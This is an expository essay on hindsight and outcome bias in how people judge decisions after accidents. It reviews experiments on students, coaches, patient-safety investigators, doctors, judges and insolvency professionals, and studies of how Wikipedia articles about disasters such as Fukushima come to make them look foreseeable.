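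In real accidents, the person who made the decision nearly always had some information that the people judging it lack. Baron and Hershey discuss a study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about another nurse's poor work, such as leaving a bed rail down. Readers thought a fall had been more probable when they were told that the patient fell out of bed. This may have been hindsight bias, but it may also have been a sensible inference, because a patient who falls is more likely to have been confused or restless, and the nurse could have seen that.

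Someone who knows almost nothing about a decision except that it turned out badly can reasonably suspect it was a bad one. This suspicion is most useful when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew, a problem outsiders can face when judging AI companies that keep their safety data private. But it should weaken as more facts become known. An investigator at the second chemical plant might begin by wondering whether the technician had heard the valve scraping. If interviews, sensor records and the maintenance log all show that the valve had seemed normal, the explosion no longer supports that suspicion. A thorough investigation therefore makes the outcome weaker evidence about the decision, although the investigator may by then find the outcome harder to ignore.

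### What a single result can teach

Outcomes can also improve estimates for later decisions of the same kind. Drawing a card, replacing it and reshuffling helps a player predict the next draw if the deck's composition is unknown, but not if the deck is an ordinary one, because the player already knows the odds. Accidents are usually more like the unknown deck, because nobody knows the exact odds.

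Suppose engineers think that skipping the test on this type of valve leads to an explosion either once in 100 times or once in 1,000, and they consider both rates equally likely. Their average estimate is 0.55 percent. One explosion makes the higher rate ten times as likely as the lower one and raises the average to about 0.92 percent. One uneventful night lowers it only to about 0.548 percent. Roughly 250 skipped tests in a row without an explosion would be needed to favor the lower rate as strongly as a single explosion favors the higher one.

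So it can be right to learn a great deal from a disaster and almost nothing from a night without one. But the two plants have the same valve and the same history of passed tests, so the engineers should raise their estimate of the risk at both. A reader who raises it only for the plant that exploded, with no sign that its valve was different, is drawing a conclusion that the explosion doesn't support.

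### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden challenges the assumption that hindsight is irrational. He argues that an outcome is evidence about both what information was available beforehand and how strongly that information supported the outcome. The nurse's restless patient is an example of the first. The second is more surprising, because it applies even when the reader has the complete file.

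It is hard to estimate from a file how probable an explosion was, and a careful reader will admit that their estimate may be too high or too low. Learning that the explosion happened makes it more likely that the estimate was too low, so the reader should raise it even though the file hasn't changed.

In a simple model, m is the reader's estimate and v is the variance that expresses their doubt about it. If the reader treats the correct figure as the event's chance of happening, and the event happens, the estimate should rise to m + v/m. The increase, v/m, is larger when the reader was more doubtful.

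By this formula, the gap between the groups in Fischhoff's experiments does not by itself prove that any of the students reasoned badly. Each experiment had four possible outcomes, so the probabilities averaged 25 percent before any report. The average gain of 10.8 points would be reasonable for someone whose doubt about the 25 percent had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is believable after reading 150 words about an obscure war.

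Hedden's argument applies less well to Fischhoff's other findings. Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and a report of a British victory is weak evidence of what they would have said. The outcomes of President Nixon's trips are equally weak evidence of what people had predicted beforehand. The argument also doesn't justify the ratings of the roulette gambles, because the odds were exact and the outcome gave no reason to revise them.

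Hedden's argument supports an accident investigator who concludes that the file pointed to an explosion more strongly than it first seemed to. It does not support the claim that the technician should have seen this. If the investigator needed to know about the explosion to recognise what the evidence meant, the technician had to interpret the evidence without that knowledge.

### Moral luck

Some people would accept that both technicians made equally bad decisions and still blame the second one more. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, after a pair of 1976 papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. An equally careless driver who meets no child has much less to reproach himself with, though neither driver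 controlled whether a child ran into the road. Many people feel both that the first driver is more to blame and that nobody should be blamed for things outside their control, which is inconsistent.

*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten preregistered experiments, with about 2,000 people, on why outcomes affect blame. When the outcome was harmful rather than neutral, people thought harm had been more probable, and they then judged the person who acted more negligent and more culpable. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the higher probability estimate is a distortion. If they are right, the feeling that the unlucky driver deserves more blame is weak evidence for moral luck, because it depends partly on a mistaken estimate of the risk.

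Higher estimates of the risk probably don't fully explain why outcomes affect people's judgments. The roulette players had known odds, and people in the replication had to confirm that they knew the 8 percent death rate, but the result still affected ratings in both cases. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that people may not fully believe the figures they are given, though that is easier to imagine for an operation than for a roulette wheel. These two studies also asked how good a decision was rather than how much blame it deserved, so they don't directly contradict Kneer and Skoczeń.

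If moral luck is real, it could justify holding the second technician answerable for four deaths and the first for none. There are also practical reasons to do so. Baron and Hershey note that it is often hard to establish what someone knew, and that the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. A rule that punishes severe harm more heavily may also set a clearer precedent. These arguments concern punishment and liability. They don't show that skipping the test was a worse decision at the second plant, or that the second technician is more likely to skip another one, which are the questions a preventive inquiry needs to answer.

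### When harmless results excuse risky choices

The same bias protects the first technician from blame. If people judge the decision to skip a test by what happened next, skipping it looks acceptable when nothing goes wrong that night. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because they treat near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards.

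Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe their first study in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In the second, a near miss, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send data because of its chance alignment with the sun. In the third, the alignment was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

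The near miss should have lowered their opinion, because it showed that the flaw the manager had declined to investigate was real. Readers of the trouble-free version had no such evidence. Readers of the near-miss version focused too much on how the event ended, at the expense of what it revealed.

Another experiment, described in the 2011 article, tested whether near misses also affect what people do next. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe sandstorm was forecast. Such a storm had a 40 percent chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms undamaged. About 75 percent of them chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

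Both groups said they accepted the 40 percent figure, but the participants who knew about the earlier storms were more comfortable with it. Dillon and Tinsley call this a difference between the risk people feel and the statistical risk they can calculate. Those participants could instead have defended driving by arguing that the rover's record showed 40 percent to be too high. That would have been learning from repeated cases, because several safe trips are evidence against a risk that large.

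Near misses similarly influence how people think about natural disasters. Newswise summarises studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin in which risk professionals and the public took less protective action against floods or hurricanes after a near miss. In a passage that Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the same researchers say that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Some near misses have the opposite effect. In the title of their paper, the researchers write that near misses can "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions.

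How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on what they hear about it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people considered a hurricane threat after reading about an earlier near miss or reading nothing about one. Those who read about a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who read nothing about one. They were also more optimistic, which partly explained their choices. Reading about a near miss with visible damage did not make people less likely to protect themselves.

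Evidence from a real evacuation is less worrying. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 paper by Dow and Cutter on two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, struck North Carolina instead. If people treat a missed disaster as proof of safety, we would expect many to have ignored the warnings about the second, Fran, but Dow and Cutter found no evidence of this. Their finding doesn't directly contradict the experiments, though, because a storm that goes elsewhere may feel more like a false alarm than a lucky escape.

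### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Professional basketball provides a large field test of the bias in both directions. A team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one, so the coach has little more reason to change the team after the loss than after the win. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined whether coaches changed their strategy after narrow losses anyway.

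The economists' data covered more than 20,000 games in the NBA, the top American basketball league. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Teams that lost by a point had nearly the same winning percentage over the five games before or after as teams that won by a point. BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a release from the economists' university, gives a bigger difference, with line-up changes after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins. That would make a change about 33 percent more likely after a narrow loss. The two accounts may define a narrow result differently.

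The economists also measured one kind of luck, the opponents' free-throw shooting. A free throw is an unobstructed shot awarded after a foul, and a coach has almost no control over how well the other team shoots them. Betting markets couldn't predict it either. Yet if the opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70, the coach became about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. The effect is tiny, but it is hard to explain as a response to how well the coach's own team had played.

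BYU reports that the economists' model estimates these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team per season. Platt, one of the three economists, says that narrow losers overreact while narrow winners become complacent. A coach who barely wins with a poor line-up may therefore keep it, just as a plant manager may keep an unsafe shift pattern because it has not yet caused an explosion.

*Replication* (Meier, Flepp and Franck, 2023) found the same pattern in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it has weakened over time. Some coaches may know that a one-point loss means little but change the line-up because owners and fans expect a response, so the pattern doesn't prove that coaches misjudge their own decisions. In such cases, it is partly the owners and fans who show outcome bias.

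## Do professional investigators and judges show these biases?

Investigators and judges, unlike coaches and team owners, are not supposed to have a stake in the results they evaluate, and many are trained to set a known outcome aside. In most experiments, knowing the outcome still affects their judgments, though there is an important exception among judges.

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents based on real ones. One involved a fall, one an X-ray and one a wrong dose. Each came with an investigation's findings, and versions of the same incident differed only in what happened to the patient. Every participant read one incident that ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death. They rated each incident on scales from 1 to 5 and chose up to five recommendations from a list of eight, two of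 them punitive.

| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the staff | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive recommendations chosen | 42 | 45 | 67 |
| People choosing a punitive recommendation | 40 | 41 | 62 |

The increase in responsibility is only about a quarter of a point, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.41). Punitive recommendations were hardly more common after severe harm than after none, but were about 50 percent more common when the patient died. Even then, they made up only 8 percent of the recommendations people chose.

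The outcome most affected how important people thought it was to investigate. Lea and colleagues point out that each incident arguably offered the same lessons however it ended, so an organisation that favours investigating harmful incidents will learn less than it could from harmless ones.

Participants may have had hindsight bias even though their avoidability ratings were flat. Everyone knew that something had gone wrong, even in the harmless versions, so the study had no foresight group for comparison. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may be why all the ratings were so high, but their study can't test this.

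### What 41 experts can show about expertise

The participants included 41 experts in patient safety. Thirty had worked in healthcare, completed at least ten investigations, trained in safety or investigation and held a job in the field. The other eleven had backgrounds such as research and human factors engineering. The first group gave an average responsibility rating of 2.82 and the second 2.66, compared with 3.39 for healthcare staff and 3.67 for the public.

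Lea and colleagues conclude that experts showed less outcome bias, but their averages combine all three outcomes. The averages show that experts blamed staff less, but they don't show whether the outcome affected experts' ratings less. For example, a reviewer who rates responsibility at 2 after a harmless incident and 3 after a death assigns less blame than one who rates it at 4 both times, but shows more outcome bias.

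The punitive recommendations are more informative because the paper reports them by both group and outcome. The share of people choosing a punitive recommendation was 25 percent for harmless incidents and 34 percent for deaths among the public, 13 and 25 percent among healthcare staff, and 15 and 24 percent among experts. The increase was about as large among experts as among the public.

Among the experts, though, that increase was from six people to ten. Even if four experts became punitive when the patient died and none changed in the other direction, which is the clearest pattern these totals allow, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The study therefore can't establish that experts are biased in this way, but it also gives no good reason to think they are immune.

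### Doctors reviewing other doctors

The evidence is better for doctors who review each other's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to assess 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

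Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one in the summary lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some of the lost ratings may have gone to "impossible to judge" rather than to criticism, and a few reviewers may reasonably have suspected that a permanent injury meant something was missing from the summary. Still, a shift of about 30 points is large for reviewers assessing their own specialty.

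Neither Aiyer and colleagues nor Caplan and colleagues had a group that read the cases without an outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included one in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They sent four cases from an American study, ranging from excellent to poor care, to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. The doctors were told that the patient had done well or badly, or were not told the outcome. The table shows the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate in three of the cases.

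| Case | Intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

A bad outcome roughly halved approval of the good care, while a good outcome barely raised it. Hardly any doctors approved of the poor care to begin with, so a bad outcome could lower approval only a little, but a good outcome tripled the share who found it adequate. A review board with this bias would condemn some good care and pass some poor care because of how the patient fared.

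In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised that the bad outcome was rare, whichever ending they had read.

The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. Learning that it had happened raised the average estimate from 15 to 32 percent for the abdominal pain and from 49 to 62 percent for the chest pain. Across the four cases, the estimated odds rose by an average factor of about 1.8, close to the doubling Fischhoff found among students.

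Years of experience made no difference to the doctors' ratings, but two thirds of the doctors had practised for at least ten years, so there were few beginners for comparison. Only one doctor had experience with a medical disciplinary committee, so the study provides little evidence about professional investigators.

Knowing the outcome can also change how experts read the evidence itself. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the chest X-ray differently from those who don't.

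Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect on written evidence in a study of doctors in England and Wales, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*. They ran focus groups on a case from a published homicide investigation. Each group first discussed the patient's risks without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the facilitators told the group that the case had ended in a homicide, a suicide or no incident.

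The doctors did not change the treatment they favoured, but they changed their account of the case. Those who heard about a homicide put more emphasis than before on passages about risk to others. Those who heard about a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the risk to others. Those who learned that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan. These are preliminary results from a sample of ten, and some of the changes might have come simply from talking for longer, but the changes resemble the shifts in Fischhoff's relevance ratings.

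### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers who all know the outcome can still reach different conclusions. In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, doctors examined the records of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, and rated 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. But when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others usually disagreed.

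Because every patient had died, the study can't measure outcome bias. It matters here because unreliable reviewers can make a rare failing look common. Suppose that 2 deaths in 100 were truly preventable, and that a reviewer recognises both but also wrongly judges 5 percent of the other 98 to be preventable. The reviewer will report about seven preventable deaths, about five of which were not preventable. An inquiry that relies on one person's reading of a fatal case can make the same kind of error even if that person isn't inclined to be harsh.

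The reviewers may have leaned towards leniency. A critique in the newsletter of the American Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF 2001) argued that doctors had by then heard alarming figures for deaths from medical error, did not want to believe them, and may have wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. The critique also noted that the 6 percent was close to the 8 percent in an earlier study whose reviewers had no such motive. This is somewhat reassuring about the total, but two groups of reviewers can reach similar totals without identifying the right deaths.

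### A flood judged before and after

These biases are a bigger problem in court because a finding of negligence depends on what the defendant should have known before the harm. Under a common legal test, a reasonable person would have taken a precaution if it cost less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around this test. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched a slide show with about half an hour of recorded testimony. Some acted as members of a city committee deciding whether to hire an operator to watch a new drawbridge during the winter, in case ice or debris lodged under it and caused a flood. The rest acted as jurors and learned that the city had decided against an operator, that a barge and ice had then blocked the river under the bridge, and that the resulting flood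 had damaged a bakery.

The witnesses gave both groups essentially the same evidence. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the new bridge. A retired dock inspector recalled boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years, though he couldn't name the occasions. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so paying for the operator was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The judge told the jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

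Of the committee members, 24 percent would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The two groups' estimates of the risk differed much less. Combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report gives a mean of about 9 percent for the committee members and 13 percent for the jurors. If many people start just below the legal threshold, a modest rise in their estimates can more than double the number of adverse verdicts. Some jurors may instead have decided on a verdict first and then chosen an estimate to match, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge.

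Half of the jurors heard an extra instruction meant to remove the bias. The judge asked them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and reminded them at the end that hindsight is always 20/20. Of these jurors, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the others. With about 25 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of nearly 30 points to an increase of about 25, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction helped. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, people had to state reasons for other outcomes, whereas these jurors only had to think about how things could have turned out differently.

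The difference between the two groups doesn't show which one judged the risk more accurately. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. If so, the committee members underestimated the danger, and the jurors' estimates may have been closer to the real risk. The verdicts would still be unfair to the city if its decision had seemed reasonable beforehand.

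### Judges on negligence and police searches

Professional judges showed hindsight bias in a German experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, which Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises. The 84 judges, who had one to eight years of trial experience, read a criminal case with or without its harmful outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm had been more foreseeable, and so more often found the defendant negligent.

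The effect disappeared when the question was whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the two groups understood this vaguer question differently, with one group thinking of the harm that had occurred and the other guessing what sort of harm was meant.

American judges have shown much less hindsight bias when ruling on police searches. Before most searches the police need probable cause, which roughly means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A judge may rule on probable cause before a search, when the police request a warrant, or after a search without a warrant, when deciding whether to admit the evidence. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments in which 900 state and federal judges ruled on hypothetical cases of both kinds. The judges made similar rulings whether or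 not they knew what the search had uncovered.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) also found that judges could set aside the result of a search. But the same judges had difficulty ignoring a plaintiff's criminal record, a demand made during settlement talks and several other kinds of inadmissible information, even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. Their success with searches was therefore not due to a general ability to disregard information.

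The 900 judges did show some hindsight bias. Knowing what the search found seemed to affect their estimates of what it had been likely to find, but not their rulings. One plausible explanation is that judges decide probable cause by comparing the facts with established rules, so they don't have to estimate the odds themselves. They are less protected from the bias in negligence cases, where they have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable. If this is right, an investigator with fixed criteria for what counts as a failure should be less vulnerable than one who asks whether somebody should have foreseen the accident. The experiments with judges did not test that directly.

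Ordinary people seem to find it harder than judges do to set aside what a search found. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a study by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Both groups sympathised more with the person suing when the search had found nothing. Awarding damages is a different task from ruling on evidence, so the comparison with judges is loose, but it is one of the better hints that professional training can help with a specific, familiar question.

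The evidence about judges may also look worse than it should. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), Rachlinski and Wistrich say that research on judges probably concentrates too much on their failings. That is a reason to give some weight to a large study in which researchers looked for a failing and did not find it.

### A company director before and after bankruptcy

The closest test of how professionals judge a company's conduct comes from insolvency law. For *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* (2020), Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues recruited 1,729 specialists, mostly lawyers, accountants and insolvency practitioners. More than 80 percent said their work included investigating or deciding on liability. After excluding people who had read the case too quickly, the researchers had 633 participants in the first experiment and 836 in the second.

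The participants read about 400 words on a listed company in financial trouble. Its new chief executive proposed a rescue plan, and shareholders were sceptical because of the high risks. The text either stopped there or went on to describe the company's bankruptcy. The table gives the average answers and the effect sizes (d). Strohmaier and colleagues report the first two effect sizes, and the other four are calculated from their averages.

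| Judgment | Study | No outcome | After bankruptcy | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of bankruptcy | 1 | 48.5% | 52.1% | 0.20 |
| Probability of bankruptcy | 2 | 34.0% | 41.9% | 0.49 |
| How bad the plan was (scale of 1 to 11) | 1 | 4.83 | 6.19 | 0.66 |
| How bad the plan was (scale of 1 to 7) | 2 | 3.63 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Legal responsibility (scale of 1 to 7) | 1 | 2.39 | 2.82 | 0.42 |
| Legal responsibility (scale of 1 to 7) | 2 | 3.28 | 3.32 | 0.03 |

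The first estimate of hindsight bias is below the average of 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, and the second is above it. Strohmaier and colleagues note that the meta-analysis also found no difference between experts and other people. Participants in the first study gave a single probability and were told to ignore the bankruptcy. Those in the second divided 100 percent among several possible endings, a more common method that may explain the larger effect.

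In the second study, another group read that the company had been saved. They rated the plan's badness at 2.53 on average, more than a point lower than the group told no outcome (d of about 0.90). Learning of success improved people's ratings of the plan more than learning of failure worsened them.

Some of the change in the plan's ratings may be reasonable, because these professionals, unlike Baron and Hershey's participants, did not know the odds. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats outcomes as potential evidence about decisions and criticises courts for handling them in a "scattershot fashion". This defence doesn't apply to the probability estimates in the first study, because the question there was how likely bankruptcy had been when the chief executive presented the plan.

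The results for legal responsibility are harder to interpret. Participants who were told of the bankruptcy held the director more responsible in the first study but not in the second. In the second study, the group that wasn't told an outcome had to imagine the bankruptcy before answering, so both groups had much the same outcome in mind. That study also dropped a question about negligence that may have produced much of the earlier effect. Either way, professionals who think worse of a director's plan don't necessarily hold the director more liable for it.

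Strohmaier and colleagues investigated whether a wish to blame somebody contributes to these biases. They asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, because earlier research had linked that belief to support for punishment. In the first study, the bankruptcy worsened opinions of the plan almost twice as much among people who believed strongly in free will as among those who believed in it weakly. The second study found a similar pattern after the bankruptcy but not after the rescue, when there was nobody to blame. This fits the idea that people blame first and find reasons afterwards, though the researchers did not directly measure the wish to punish.

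The chief executive in this case took a risk openly and broke no rule. The figures are therefore a better guide to how professionals judge a risky business decision that fails than to how they would judge a lapse, such as skipping a safety check the company had promised.

### What vignettes leave out

All of the experiments above gave people a finished account to judge, so they couldn't detect bias in how evidence is gathered. Real investigators may work for months and have to find the evidence themselves, usually after they know the outcome. At the second chemical plant, they would already know about the explosion when they decided whom to interview and which maintenance logs to request. If they looked harder for signs of a faulty valve than for signs of a sound one, their file would be one-sided and would mislead even a fair reader.

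A longer inquiry also lets investigators find out what the technician knew, which someone reading a vignette has to guess, and they may discover that other plants skip the same test without trouble. But more time to think doesn't reduce hindsight bias by itself. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that the bias comes from careful causal reasoning rather than snap judgments, and that only certain kinds of deliberation reduce it, such as working out how the same facts could have led to another result.

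Teams might correct individual members' mistakes or reinforce them. Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that the effect of group deliberation on hindsight bias was unknown, and Lea and colleagues still list it as a question for future research. They warn of groupthink, and that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows instead of what only one member has noticed. Every member of an accident inquiry is sure to know the outcome, so this tendency may draw discussion toward it.

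In the experience of Lea and colleagues, one person often investigates a less serious hospital incident alone, and even in a team a single lead is likely to do most of the analysis. The outcome can then influence that person's decisions at several stages, from whether to open an inquiry to whom to hold responsible and what to recommend. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects could add up over one investigation. Their experiment measured each judgment separately, so it can't show how large the combined effect would be.

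## How do written accounts make a disaster look foreseeable?

Most people learn about a disaster from an inquiry report, a news story or an encyclopedia article rather than from the evidence investigators collect. The author nearly always knew the outcome, and if the author's hindsight bias affects the text, readers can become biased too.

### Wikipedia before and after the event

Researchers can test this with Wikipedia because it keeps every earlier version of its articles, including those from before an event. A 2018 study led by Aileen Oeberst, part of von der Beck's dissertation, examined German Wikipedia articles about 33 events, including elections, official and personal decisions, sports events, scientific discoveries and disasters. For each event, the researchers compared the last version before it happened, the first version that mentioned it and the version from eight weeks afterwards.

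Ten raters who did not know the research questions read each of the 99 versions and rated how strongly it suggested that a particular event was likely to happen, from 1 (no particular event) to 5 (highly suggested). They rated the earliest version before they saw the later ones.

In five of the six categories, the ratings did not change significantly. For disasters, they were higher eight weeks after the event than before it (p = 0.04). There were only six disasters, so this result needs support from other studies.

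The timing of the increase suggests that the raters' own hindsight bias doesn't explain the result. If it did, their ratings should have risen with the first version that told them about the disaster, but they didn't (p = 0.83). They rose only after editors had had eight weeks to add explanations, which fits causal model theory.

The bias was hard to spot in the wording. The raters also counted explicit phrases such as "It was not surprising that", and found on average only 0.68 per article before the events and 0.51 eight weeks after. A computer count of words about causes, certainty and similar ideas rose slightly, from 3.15 to 3.49 percent of the text. That increase was not confined to disasters, so the two measures differ on how widespread the bias was.

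The article on Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, which an earthquake and tsunami wrecked in March 2011, shows how edits can make a disaster look foreseeable without adding anything false. The version from just before the disaster did not suggest that one was coming, but the version from eight weeks later strongly did. According to von der Beck, this was mainly because editors had added facts that were known before the disaster but missing from the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor.

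Those facts were useful to anyone reading about the plant in May 2011, but the later article is a poor guide to what a well-informed person had in mind before the disaster.

### Do Wikipedia's rules help?

Wikipedia's editors must use verifiable information from reliable sources, leave out their own theories and write neutrally. Oeberst's team suggested that these rules may keep hindsight bias out of most articles. But an editor can follow every rule and still choose mostly facts that point towards the outcome. The team thought articles about disasters were especially prone to this bias because disasters are surprising and harmful, which makes people want an explanation. Disasters also attract many new editors, who do all their research after the event.

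Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, tested for hindsight bias in individuals and in a Wikipedia article about the same state election. One group of participants judged the election before and after the result, while others rated versions of the article. The researchers found hindsight bias in the individuals but not in the article, even after allowing for the raters' own bias. The title is broader than the evidence. The study covered only one election, and the earlier study had already found no significant bias in articles about elections, so the result doesn't show that Wikipedia does better than individuals on disasters.

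Later evidence is less favourable to Wikipedia. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, examined 40 more Wikipedia articles and found hindsight bias across various kinds of events. They also ran three preregistered experiments in which a total of 720 people wrote or edited articles. The amount of bias depended on how motivated the writers were to make sense of the event and whether they had information about its causes. The experiments found no support for the idea that content rules affect it.

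If Meuer and colleagues are right, the rules probably aren't why most articles in the 2018 study looked unbiased. That study had only five or six events in each category, so it could easily have missed a modest bias outside disasters. People who write inquiry reports are in the position that Meuer and colleagues found riskiest, because their job is to explain the accident and they usually know more about its causes than anyone else.

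### Writing about a dam

Real Wikipedia articles can't show whether the bias comes from the authors, because nobody knows what the authors believed. Von der Beck and her colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people wrote a Wikipedia-style article about a fictitious dam in the Spanish Pyrenees. Everyone received the same eleven short news items, including one about the dam's state-of-the-art construction and one about protests by people who thought it unsafe. Some participants also learned that the dam had collapsed in 1993 and flooded nearby villages. The researchers explained Wikipedia's rules and gave everyone 35 to 40 minutes to write, either alone or in a group of three.

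Participants who knew about the collapse put its probability at 21.7 percent on average, despite instructions to ignore this knowledge. Those who did not know put it at 7.1 percent. The first group's odds were therefore about 3.6 times as high, a larger increase than the doubling Fischhoff found.

Three raters, who did not know which writers had learned of the collapse, then judged how strongly each article made a disaster seem likely, inevitable and foreseeable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the articles averaged 2.49 when the writers knew about the collapse and 1.92 when they did not (d ≈ 0.74). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random article by writers who knew would score higher than a random article by writers who didn't about 70% of the time. The writers had followed the rules, mostly using neutral language and often citing the news items.

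If an article mentioned the collapse, the raters could have told which group its writers were in, which weakens the result. Articles that seemed more suggestive tended to come from writers who thought the collapse more likely, and the researchers took this as evidence that the bias passed from writer to text. But their analysis, as they describe it, does not separate the two groups, so the link may simply reflect the difference between them. The real Wikipedia articles provide some reassurance, because their ratings did not rise when they first mentioned a disaster.

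Articles written by groups were as suggestive as those written by individuals. Von der Beck cites two earlier studies in which groups showed as much hindsight bias as individuals and one in which they showed more. The reason may be that every member of a group knows the outcome and makes the same mistake, so nobody can correct it.

The effect may be stronger in practice than in the experiment, because the writers did not have to search for evidence, and they read all eleven items before they learned about the collapse.

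### From the text to the reader

Von der Beck's group also tested whether a suggestive article affects people who already know the outcome. One study involved 135 people who had never heard of a 2009 accident that killed 75 people at a hydroelectric power station in Siberia. One group read general information about the station, a second also read two sentences about the accident and its cause, and a third read the Wikipedia article written after the accident. The researchers told the two groups that knew about the accident to ignore it when estimating its probability.

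| Average judgment | General information | With two sentences on the accident | With the Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the accident | 17.5% | 18.5% | 25.8% |
| Inevitability (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.27 |
| Foreseeability (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.96 | 2.08 | 2.32 |

People who read the article gave the highest ratings for inevitability, likelihood and foreseeability. They clearly thought the accident more inevitable than people who read only two sentences about it did (d = 0.62), but the other two differences could be due to chance. Nobody read an equally detailed but balanced article, so we can't tell from the study whether the article's slant or its amount of detail was responsible.

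A larger study made a better comparison by using two versions of the same article. Its 446 participants, from Germany, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, the United States and Vietnam, read the Fukushima article as it stood either just before the disaster or eight weeks after it. All of them already knew what had happened. Those who read the later version rated the disaster 1.21 points more likely on a scale from 1 to 11 (roughly d = 0.4). They also rated it slightly more foreseeable, but not more inevitable.

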